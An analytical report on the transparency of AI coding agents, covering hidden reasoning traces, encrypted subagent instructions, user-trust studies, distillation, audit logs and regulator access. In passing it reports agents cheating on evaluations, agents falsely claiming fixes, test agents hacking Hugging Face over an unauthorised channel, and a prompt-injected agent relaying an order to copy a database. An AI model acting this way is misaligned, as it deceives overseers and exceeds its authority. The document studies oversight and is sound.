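People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the answer, so the figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The trace seems to have helped people recognise right answers but not wrong ones. If these rates applied to the agent in the earlier example, a user who could read the trace would accept about 60 good changes instead of 48, and about 11 faulty ones either way.

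The paper also concludes that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements. A 7-point fall in the acceptance of wrong answers would occur by chance about three times in ten, even if every judgement were independent. The 15-point rise in the acceptance of right answers with the trace is less likely to be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are promising but need a larger test.

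Participants judged answers less accurately overall when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87 per cent of those answers, and 44 per cent of the ones they accepted were wrong. When they didn't find the trace helpful, they accepted only 36 per cent, perhaps because a confusing trace made them more wary of the answer.

Participants also rated the full trace as the least helpful text for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest rating to the one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards. That argument also led them to accept more wrong answers than any other text did. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which people who saw a single explanation found it as trustworthy when it was unfaithful as when it was genuine.

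Other experiments suggest that people judge answers better when they are given something they can check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study of people using ChatGPT to answer factual questions, followed by a controlled experiment with answers from a fictional model called Theta. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible contradictions made them rely less on wrong ones.

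But people don't always act on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a test of an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in a model's answers about academic papers. Each of the 26 or so participants tried both this interface and a simpler one. They reported trusting the model less when they could see the evidence (a medium-sized effect of 0.44 standard deviations), but their reliance on its answers didn't differ significantly. Time pressure may be part of the reason, since several participants did little editing.

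*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to an agent's work, a preliminary one in which people assessed plans made by language models and by conventional planning software. Trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. Explanations helped people assess the plans more accurately but had little effect on trust. When the model could revise its plan, trust seemed to rise, but people didn't become significantly better at assessing the plans.

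A small study in *LLM4Trust* (2026) found a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. These averages don't show whether the volunteers understood more or just followed a model that was usually right. If they were following it, they would have done worse whenever the model was wrong.

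None of these experiments involved a coding agent. A developer can often run the code, which Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't do. If a good test would reveal the fault, she has less need to judge the agent by its reasoning. She is closer to the participants' position when ordinary tests miss the fault, as they might with a security flaw. The participants also saw the reasoning next to a finished answer, whereas a developer who watches an agent work can use its reasoning to stop it before it finishes. These results don't show how useful that is.

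### What developers say in surveys

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments, but they measure what developers say about trust and can't isolate the effect of hidden workings. The best known is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2025) asked "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in development work. Of 33,244 people who answered, 33 per cent trusted it, including 3 per cent who trusted it highly, and 46 per cent distrusted it. The most experienced developers were slightly more distrustful than average.

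Since 2024, trust had fallen from 43 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and distrust had risen from 31 per cent, according to Shein's (2025) *Stack Overflow: Stark Increase in Developers' Distrust of AI Tools*. Over the same period, the share of respondents who used AI tools or planned to use them rose from 76 to 84 per cent.

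The 2026 survey received 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). Libnanews' *Developers* reports that almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and only 6.6 per cent trusted it for important decisions. These answers aren't on the same scale as the 2025 ones, so they don't show whether trust fell further, levelled off or recovered, although TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* describes them as growing distrust.

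Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for its survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Their views on AI tools may also differ from those of developers who have stopped using the site.

In the 2025 survey, the question closest to opacity was about frustrations with AI tools. Sixteen per cent of respondents said it was hard to understand how or why the code worked, while 66 per cent complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". Even the first complaint is about the code the tool produced, not about hidden instructions or reasoning. The survey closed on 23 June 2025 (ADTmag, 2026), so Claude Code's missing summaries and Codex's encrypted instructions, which both date from 2026, can't explain the fall in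 trust.

Answers to the 2026 survey suggest that developers care about being able to check AI output. According to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*, 78.7 per cent said that source attribution was important or very important when they assessed AI-generated code or technical answers. This fits the experiments, where sources did more than explanations to help people reject wrong answers. It doesn't show that developers want to read an agent's entire reasoning.

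Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and so has a commercial interest in the result, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). If the figures are roughly right, many developers rely on AI code more than their stated distrust would suggest, much like the participants in the *PaperTrail* test.

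A newer survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, covered 28,945 developers. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 58 per cent said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 46 per cent felt less ownership of their code. Both figures suggest that checking has become a larger part of the job, though neither measures trust. More checking would make a good record of what the agent did more useful, but would leave developers less time to read it.

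### Unease among Claude Code's customers

On 27 May 2026, Bloomberg published Olson's (2026) *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*. As Tangermann recounts in *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models*, developers at Claude Code workshops in London told Olson they worried about how much autonomy the agents had and who would be accountable if something went wrong. Some pointed out that recent versions of Claude Code no longer displayed the text describing the model's reasoning.

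Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told Olson that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the problem was too little communication rather than a lack of controls. She had a point about communication, because users could turn the reasoning summaries back on if they knew about the setting. But a tool can be well protected against attackers and still leave its user unable to tell why it changed a file.

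The article is good evidence that some paying customers were uneasy, partly because the reasoning was hidden. Tangermann doesn't say how many developers complained, and people who attend a workshop on Claude Code are hardly typical of all developers. These customers also had several worries, so we can't tell how much their unease would have eased if Anthropic had restored the text.

### Less clutter or a breach of faith?

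Providers have a reasonable case for showing less, because an agent that works for hours produces more text than anyone can read. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study found the full trace less helpful than the shorter alternatives, which lends this some support. But the study's results also show that it is risky to choose a display by asking people which they prefer. Anthropic cited its staff's preference when it defended hiding Claude Code's file names, but that preference doesn't show whether staff caught as many mistakes without the file names.

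The case against removing detail rests mainly on user complaints, such as those from Claude Code users who had relied on seeing the model's thinking to know when to interrupt it. *From IDE to Black Box*, a post on Google's developer forum, makes a similar complaint about Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Its author says that file changes and commands used to be easier to follow, and that developers want "AI-assisted development, not AI-hidden development". The author claims to speak for most advanced users, but the post had only one like.

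Such complaints can't establish how many users feel this way, but they describe losing a display that users had learned to work with, which the experiments didn't test. Palod and colleagues gave each group one kind of display from the start. A developer who has spent months checking the display for mistakes loses that way of catching them when it is removed, and may still rely on the agent as much as before. A provider could measure this by removing the detail for a random half of its existing users and counting how many faulty changes each half accepted.

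Users also have to decide how far to trust the provider, as well as the code. If a company removes useful information without warning, users can reasonably trust it less, even if the agent works as well as before, because the company may do so again. Advance notice and a clearly labelled setting would address that.

Users can also trust a tool too much when its maker doesn't tell them about problems. LeadDev reports that when Claude Code's quality fell in the spring of 2026, users assumed that the problem was their own. They had good reason to rely on the agent less during those weeks, but they lacked the information to know it.

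The instructions that Codex encrypts describe what a subagent was supposed to do, whereas most of the material in these experiments was argument that an answer was correct. A user could compare the subagent's work with the instructions, much as she might check a claim against its source. Seeing them is therefore more likely than seeing a reasoning trace to improve her judgement and not just her confidence, though this is an inference from experiments on other kinds of text.

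## Should users be able to read the instructions agents give each other?

The case for letting users read these instructions is stronger than for letting them read reasoning traces, and most arguments for secrecy are weaker here. The hardest argument to answer is distillation, because AI companies say rivals are copying their models' outputs by the million. But a user fixing a bug needs only a few instructions, and a provider could show her those without giving a rival much to copy.

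### Why users want the text

A coding agent normally acts with its user's permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that an agent has no identity or privilege level of its own. It acts with the user's full authority whether it is responding to the user's request, a file or a tool's output. A subagent that deletes a database therefore uses the user's access, even if the user never asked for the deletion.

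According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent's call to an outside service often looks the same in the log as an action by the user. Suppose a subagent downloads a customer list and the database records the download under the user's name. When her manager asks why she did it, her best defence is the instruction the subagent received, which she can't read.

She also pays for every subagent. If a parent agent starts 20 and six run the same search, she may see the duplication in their commands, but she needs to read the assignments to find out whether the parent assigned the same search six times. Payment alone is a weaker argument for access, though. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a billing system that uses signed handoffs to link each call an agent makes to the user's authorisation. That could confirm the calls came from her request without showing her the text,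 which she would need only to judge whether the work was worth buying.

There is no good substitute for reading these instructions when debugging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the task description among the things that every exchange between agents must record, because incident response and debugging depend on these records. But the guide's own sample record has fields only for details such as the task's identifier, the skill used and the outcome, and none for the description. An engineer who copied the sample could see which agent called which and whether the task succeeded, but not what the task was. Codex's log now offers roughly the same information.

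*Codex Is Still Open Source* adds that readable instructions let someone check an assignment before the subagent runs any commands. If a parent agent writes "Delete the old billing tables", a simple filter on the user's machine could spot the word "delete" and ask her first. If the instruction is encrypted, the filter can only check the command, which may be one of hundreds and may not look dangerous on its own.

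These arguments apply less to reasoning traces, which don't set another agent to work.

### Copying by the million

The best evidence in favor of secrecy comes from a report by Anthropic about its own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

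| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, orchestration |

MiniMax's campaign is the most relevant because it involved orchestration, the coordination of tools or agents, which includes the instructions agents give each other. It also accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

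The total averages about 670 exchanges per account. Depending on what Anthropic counts as an exchange, a busy developer could reach that in a few long sessions, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic describes a pattern visible only across accounts, such as variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. This strengthens the case for secrecy, because a provider can't easily identify the customers copying its model and hide the text only from them.

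According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

Both companies have a commercial interest in stopping competitors, and Anthropic also uses its report to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but outsiders can't check this evidence. It's plausible that rivals copy strong models in bulk, but the exact numbers are less certain.

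Even if the numbers are right, encrypting instructions may not do much to stop the copying. A company that wants examples of good assignments can ask a model to divide a project among five engineers and write each one's assignment, and the model will do so in an ordinary, readable answer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar with reasoning by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Codex users can also read the subagents' commands and results, which are useful training material.

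Encryption probably does make copying harder, because it hides what a model tells its subagents when working on a real codebase, and an invented exercise may not produce the same instructions. But Anthropic, the target of those 13 million exchanges, still appears to let Claude Code users read their subagents' assignments. It says it wants safeguards that work "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", and encrypting the instructions degrades the experience for anyone who has to debug a subagent.

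### Storage, trade secrets and tidy prose

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on the cryptographer's blog Cryptography Engineering, adds to the privacy explanation for encryption that the customer's machine carries the text between requests so the provider needn't store it. Encryption stops the customer from changing that text.

A provider can serve both purposes with readable text by attaching a message authentication code, a short string that only someone with the secret key can calculate. The user could read the instruction, but if she changed a word, the code would no longer match and the server would reject the message. This works equally well for instructions and reasoning traces, so a provider that encrypts either must have another reason.

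The encryption may also protect privacy less than it seems. The blogger's tests suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each probably used one key for all customers' reasoning and rarely changed it. This is hard to reconcile with Bolin's statement that OpenAI keeps the customer's decryption key, which seems to imply a separate key for each customer. OpenAI told the blogger it couldn't reproduce his findings, and he ran the tests before Codex began encrypting instructions, so the tests don't settle how OpenAI protects those instructions.

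Another possible reason is to protect trade secrets. Daniel Vaughan thinks OpenAI regards the instructions as containing "proprietary orchestration logic". Some researchers also take this concern seriously. *AI Identity* (2026), for instance, calls for permanent records of delegation that different organisations can share without exposing the details of their workflows.

However, a single instruction reveals very little about OpenAI's methods. Any experienced manager of programmers might write "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." Only a large collection of instructions would reveal those methods, so this is mostly the distillation argument again. OpenAI also publishes the standing instructions for agents in its API's multi-agent mode, which probably reveal more about its methods than one assignment. Much of an assignment also comes from the user, including her file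 names, constraints and product plans, so if the text contains trade secrets, some of them are hers.

In 2024, OpenAI argued for hiding reasoning traces because training them to please readers would make them unreliable for monitoring. This argument is harder to apply to instructions, because the subagent acts on them. If OpenAI trained parent agents to write clearer and more polite assignments, the subagents would receive those assignments, and an exact copy in the log would still be accurate. But if the model wrote a second version for the user, training could reward a reassuring copy while leaving the real instruction unchanged, and the model might learn to write the two differently. This is a reason to show users the original. The Decoder reports that some developers suspect OpenAI treats these instructions like raw reasoning traces. If so, OpenAI's reason for hiding the traces doesn't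 fit the instructions.

The remaining complaint is that nobody has time to read all this. *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026), an opinion piece in Observer, suggests that one person can read the output of five agents but only sample the output of 30. With 300 agents, "nobody is reading everything, and the log is all you have". This is a reason to keep a good log, since people will turn to it only when something has gone wrong.

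Instructions are also less likely to overload users than reasoning is. Twenty assignments of 100 words each come to 2,000 words, while a single reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A provider can show the assignments only when a user clicks to see them.

Users can also ask a model to read the log for them. *EAIR* (2026) tested an auditing agent on 100 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. The researchers had planted a failure in 44 of the runs, and the agent identified all of them. In 80 of its 81 findings, the citations led to actual steps in the record. With a simple prompt, the same model did this in 42 of 87 findings. A working citation doesn't make a diagnosis correct, and planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones. Still, an agent like this could spare users most of the reading if the log contains text it can read.

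### Five ways to share the text

The table compares five designs that fall between publishing everything and encrypting everything. They would give users some access while protecting some of what providers want to keep private.

| Design | Who can read it | What a rival could collect | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable copy in the user's log | Anyone with access to the log | Every instruction sent through its own accounts | The model, if it writes the copy separately; anyone who can edit the log |
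| Access for enterprise administrators | Administrators at companies on certain plans | Less, if the provider checks who its customers are | The provider |
| Summaries | The user | The general idea of each assignment | The provider or its model, even just by leaving something out |
| Text held by a third party | The third party, and the user after a request | Very little | The provider, before it hands over the text |
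| Delayed release | The user, weeks or months later | Instructions from older models | The provider, before the release |

A readable copy in the log, as Remizov proposed for Codex, would be the most useful for everyday work. Vaughan (2026) says that in this design Codex would reject any message whose readable field was empty. The user would always get some text, but it might not match the message delivered. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked 10 claims by agents that they had fixed something, and reports that 40 per cent of the claims about code failed. Ten claims are too few to establish a general rate, but they give some reason for caution about what agents write in their own records. A task description that the model writes separately for the log would also be unverified, so it would be better for OpenAI's server to copy the text it actually delivers.

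Someone could also alter the copy after Codex had saved it. *Ring-0 by Default* explains that the core of an operating system writes its own audit trail, but a coding agent's tools can modify the files that make up its transcript. A company can reduce the risk by sending each log entry straight to a store that the agent can't change. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such stores now exist for agents' actions.

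OpenAI could easily give enterprise administrators access to these instructions through the audit logs it already includes in its Enterprise and Edu plans. Administrators can also impose Codex settings that, according to OpenAI, users cannot override. OpenAI would know which organisations had access and could take action against any that passed the instructions to a rival.

This wouldn't keep out every rival. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the routes for education, security research and start-ups, so a provider would have to check its customers' identities carefully. A freelancer without an enterprise plan couldn't read the instructions, although she needs to know why her client's login page broke as much as anyone does. Even in a large company, a developer might have to ask an administrator to show her instructions that her own agent wrote.

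More people would read summaries, but summaries can omit important details. In the earlier example of the broken login module, the summary "Rewrite the login module" would be accurate whether or not the parent had passed on the user's constraint. *SARC* (2026) describes a related problem with summaries of a subagent's output. If the record contains only "the agent decided X", an investigator can't tell whether the agent made the decision itself or was carrying out someone else's. A form with separate fields for the goal, the constraints and the files the subagent may change would work better, because an empty constraints field would be a clue that the parent had left something out. The user would still have to trust whoever filled in the form.

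A third party could hold the text or, preferably, only a key to it. The user's log already contains the encrypted instructions, so after an incident she could send the third party the entries she needed decrypted. With only a key, the third party would have no large store of customers' text that could be stolen. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a national system that divides custody further, between two public agencies. Their records link each agent to a legally responsible owner, and anyone who wants to identify the owner must use legal powers against both agencies. That system protects identities, and its procedure would be far too slow for a developer with a failed test, so a similar arrangement for instructions would make sense only for rare and serious disputes.

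Releasing the instructions after a delay would make them less useful to rivals, who seem to want the newest model. But a developer can't wait 90 days to repair a login page, and by then she may no longer have the log. Claude Code, for example, deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. A provider that used a new encryption key each month could release old instructions by publishing old keys, but anyone who had stolen a user's log could then read them too. If the provider used one key for everyone and never changed it, publishing that key would also expose current instructions.

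A monthly quota might suit both sides better than a delay. Suppose OpenAI decrypted up to ten instructions a month per account on request. That would be enough for many debugging problems, and developers could get the exact text within minutes. A network of 24,000 fraudulent accounts could collect at most 240,000 instructions a month. That is less than 2 per cent of the number of exchanges in MiniMax's campaign but more than the number in DeepSeek's, so a quota would limit copying without ending it.

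### Proving that nobody changed the text

Most of these designs require the user to trust text she receives after the event. A hash commitment would let her check that nobody had rewritten it in the meantime.

A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. With a secure function such as SHA-256, changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same one. The log would store the commitment

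c = H(m, r)

where m is the instruction and r is a long random value. In Codex it could work like this:

1. The parent's model writes m on OpenAI's server. The server chooses r, calculates c and sends c to the user's machine with the encrypted instruction.
2. Codex saves c in the log. Nobody can work out the instruction from it.
3. After a failure, OpenAI gives the user m and r.
4. She calculates H(m, r) on her own machine. If the result equals c, this is the text that OpenAI committed to at the time.

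Without the random value r, someone with the log could guess instructions by hashing likely ones, such as "Run the tests", and looking for a match. The server could put r inside the encrypted block that the user already keeps, so OpenAI wouldn't have to store it.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) uses hashes for a similar purpose when agents from different organisations work together. Its log identifies the agent that made each request, the model, the time and the tool, but keeps only a hash of what the agent passed to the tool. The organisation signs each entry. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break its link with the next. Deleting the last few entries wouldn't break any link, so someone outside the organisation needs to keep a record of how long the log should be.

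Commitments also let OpenAI prove to a user what an encrypted instruction contained without handing over the decryption key. If the same key protects every customer's text, sharing it would expose all of that text. Disclosing m and r would reveal only the one instruction.

The commitment doesn't prove that the subagent received m. The server could commit to "List the old billing tables" and deliver "Delete the old billing tables", and the user's check would still succeed. The commitment also can't show that the instruction was sensible or force OpenAI to disclose it. If the only copy of c is in a log that the user can edit, OpenAI could accuse her of replacing it. OpenAI could prevent that dispute by signing c.

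*AUDITA* addresses part of the delivery problem by requiring the recipient to acknowledge every message, so that an investigator can tell when one is missing. The records are small, at 393 bytes per signed message and 118 kilobytes for a complete incident. In Codex, though, both sender and recipient run on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI would in effect be acknowledging its own messages.

Acknowledgements are more convincing when the agents belong to different companies. Observer gives the example of a patient who receives the wrong medicine after one company's agent makes a diagnosis and a pharmacy's agent checks the prescription. Each company logs its own work, but neither log shows what passed between the companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each organisation keep and sign its own part of the record and use a shared identity system to join the parts. If both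 companies also signed the message, neither could change its version later without contradicting the other's.

For Codex, readable text with an authentication code would be simpler than a commitment, and the user could read the instruction immediately. OpenAI could still substitute another text on its server, but the user would have a record of what her machine sent for the subagent. Users had such a record before June 2026, and a commitment alone wouldn't restore it.

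### Readable logs that name the wrong agent

An instruction helps the user find the cause of a failure only if she also knows which agent wrote it and which agent acted on it. Even a readable log can get this wrong. If five subagents use her account, an outside database may record their actions as hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends credentials that identify the person and the agent separately. The database could then record who authorised the action and which agent carried it out.

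Better links between records can make it much easier to identify the agent that caused a problem. *Agent-Canary-Mas* compared two sets of records in 15 kinds of case, each combining a way for agents to communicate with a type of risk. Investigators' scores fell if they missed the responsible agent or blamed an innocent one. The average score was 29.7 per cent with the systems' ordinary records and 95.5 per cent with records that linked the choice of each agent to the messages it received and the effects of its work. The researchers designed the fuller records themselves, so 95.5 per cent may be close to the best that such records can achieve.

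Signatures don't always identify a single agent as the cause either. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) tested signed records in systems where each agent passes part of its work to another. An outside auditor, run by GPT-6.1 Sol, examined the records and listed every agent that could have caused the problem. If the list contains the agent at fault and three others, its precision is 25 per cent. The user then has fewer agents to investigate but still doesn't know which one to fix.

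An investigator can also identify every agent correctly and still miss what went wrong. *Auditable Agents* proposes a measure called attribution completeness, the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain of responsibility. Codex's log might score well on this measure even with the instructions encrypted, because it records which agent started which.

According to *AI Identity*, a credential can show which model is running and that a trusted operator issued the credential, but it can't show that the agent is doing what its user wants. Suppose a parent agent reads a file containing an attacker's hidden order to copy the customer database, and passes that order to a subagent. Both agents' credentials are valid, and the log correctly shows that the parent started the subagent. The user would have to read the instruction to see that the parent had passed on an order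 she never gave.

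## What should regulators and outside auditors be able to inspect?

Regulators and outside auditors should be able to read the instructions that agents send one another, and the internal code and records that show how the provider handles them. OpenAI has let a few outside researchers read internal code on its premises, though it kept some control over what they published. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from companies that build general-purpose AI models, including those behind coding agents. But inspectors look for large dangers and broken rules, so they are unlikely to investigate why one developer's login page stopped working.

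### Five levels of access

What an inspector can learn depends on what the provider lets her see:

| Access to | What she can establish | What she can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the provider has claimed | Whether the claim is true, or what the provider left out |
| Answers to questions | The provider's position on the points she raises | Anything she didn't ask about or the provider wouldn't answer |
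| The running model | How it behaves in her tests | How it behaves elsewhere, and often why |
| Logs and reasoning traces | What agents did and what they told one another | Causes that never reached the text, and sessions nobody recorded |
| Internal code and staff | How the provider handles messages, and whether it follows its own rules | Anything outside the agreed scope, or that changes after she leaves |

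A provider can answer questions and still leave out something important. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI didn't share its risk thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them in advance. METR still had concerns about the thresholds at the end of the review.

Auditors who test a model usually have black-box access, meaning they can only send it prompts and read the outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give several reasons why this isn't enough. Nobody can try every possible input, so auditors must guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. They can't test the parts of a system separately, for example to find out whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to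 them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor who only ran Codex, like a user, couldn't read the instructions its agents send each other. Casper and colleagues recommend also giving auditors white-box access to the numbers inside the model, and what they call outside-the-box access to code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives direct evidence of how a system behaves, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is insufficient, because an audit can need more than the minimum.

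Black-box results describe the product only if the auditor tested the version that customers get. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Institute couldn't properly test the final version. Even a test of the right version can be hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

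Logs let an inspector see how an agent behaves in real work as well as in tests. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows whether an interaction involves an AI agent, and which agent it is, even when the agent acts through an outside service. Monitoring and logs can track exchanges between agents and effects that appear only later. The paper also considers privacy and the concentration of power, since whoever holds such logs knows a great deal about the people in them.

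In the earlier example, an identifier could show that a Codex agent deleted the clinic's appointment records. To find out whether the agent was following its parent agent's instructions, the inspector would need a log that includes them.

More logging also creates more to read. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that companies can design agents to record their own activity automatically, which in some respects makes agents easier to follow than human workers. But it warns that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

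*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest, she typically spends a few weeks testing one system and largely accepts what the company tells her. At the next level, she spends months reading samples of logs and internal records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests. She also checks that the tested model is the one customers get. These checks can expose carelessness but probably not a long-running deception. The two highest levels are meant to detect deception too, but weren't feasible when the paper appeared. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in more audits, though they are frank about what each level can miss.

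An auditor would need at least the second level to check how OpenAI handles instructions between agents. If OpenAI adopted Remizov's proposal for readable copies in the user's log, the auditor could check whether the copies matched what the subagents received. She would read the server's code and compare a sample of delivered messages with their copies. She could then publish the result without revealing any instructions.

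### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the office can send a provider a binding request for documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the office can evaluate models before their release.

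A provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of receiving these powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

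According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies but didn't name them. It asked some about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent other requests to companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, and also asked how they complied with copyright law.

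The reported topics do not include the instructions that coding agents send one another. The Commission could probably obtain these instructions in some cases, under either the rules on models or the rules on tools built with them.

Under the rules on models, a request from the Commission has to concern the provider's compliance. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Messages between agents can be direct evidence of both risks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and used a message board that nobody had authorised to coordinate the attack. The Commission could easily justify requesting those messages, but it would find it much harder to justify requesting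 the instruction that led a subagent to break somebody's login page.

The AI Office also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, or by another company in its group. Codex and Claude Code both fit that description. For such systems, according to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect the provider's premises and interview people. A start-up that built a coding tool on OpenAI's model would answer to a national authority instead.

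But inspectors use these powers to check whether a tool follows the AI Act, so they could demand to see an instruction only if it was relevant to a rule that covers the tool. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), the AI Office's role here is to enforce the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A badly worded assignment to a subagent would rarely break the rules now in force.

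The Commission may also find that no single company can supply the text. If a customer has zero data retention, the Commission would presumably need the encrypted log from the customer and then OpenAI's help to read it.

### METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms:

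- Each organisation sent one researcher, who had an escort on site.
- They used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.
- They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff.
- They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary.
- OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions.

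The researchers could learn far more this way than from black-box tests, but the public received less than in some earlier evaluations. For one of those, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies provided METR with internal models, their raw reasoning traces, and other non-public information. METR could still state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge how far to rely on a report without revealing secrets. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

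The pilot also had an end date. OpenAI later said it had fixed the problems in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

Outside researchers working at a company's offices can see only the records the company finds for them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to spend two, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have written their report from incomplete records.

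### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch training, follow the company's decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators could see or how they should report it.

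The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it only redacted confidential information.

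On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators:

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
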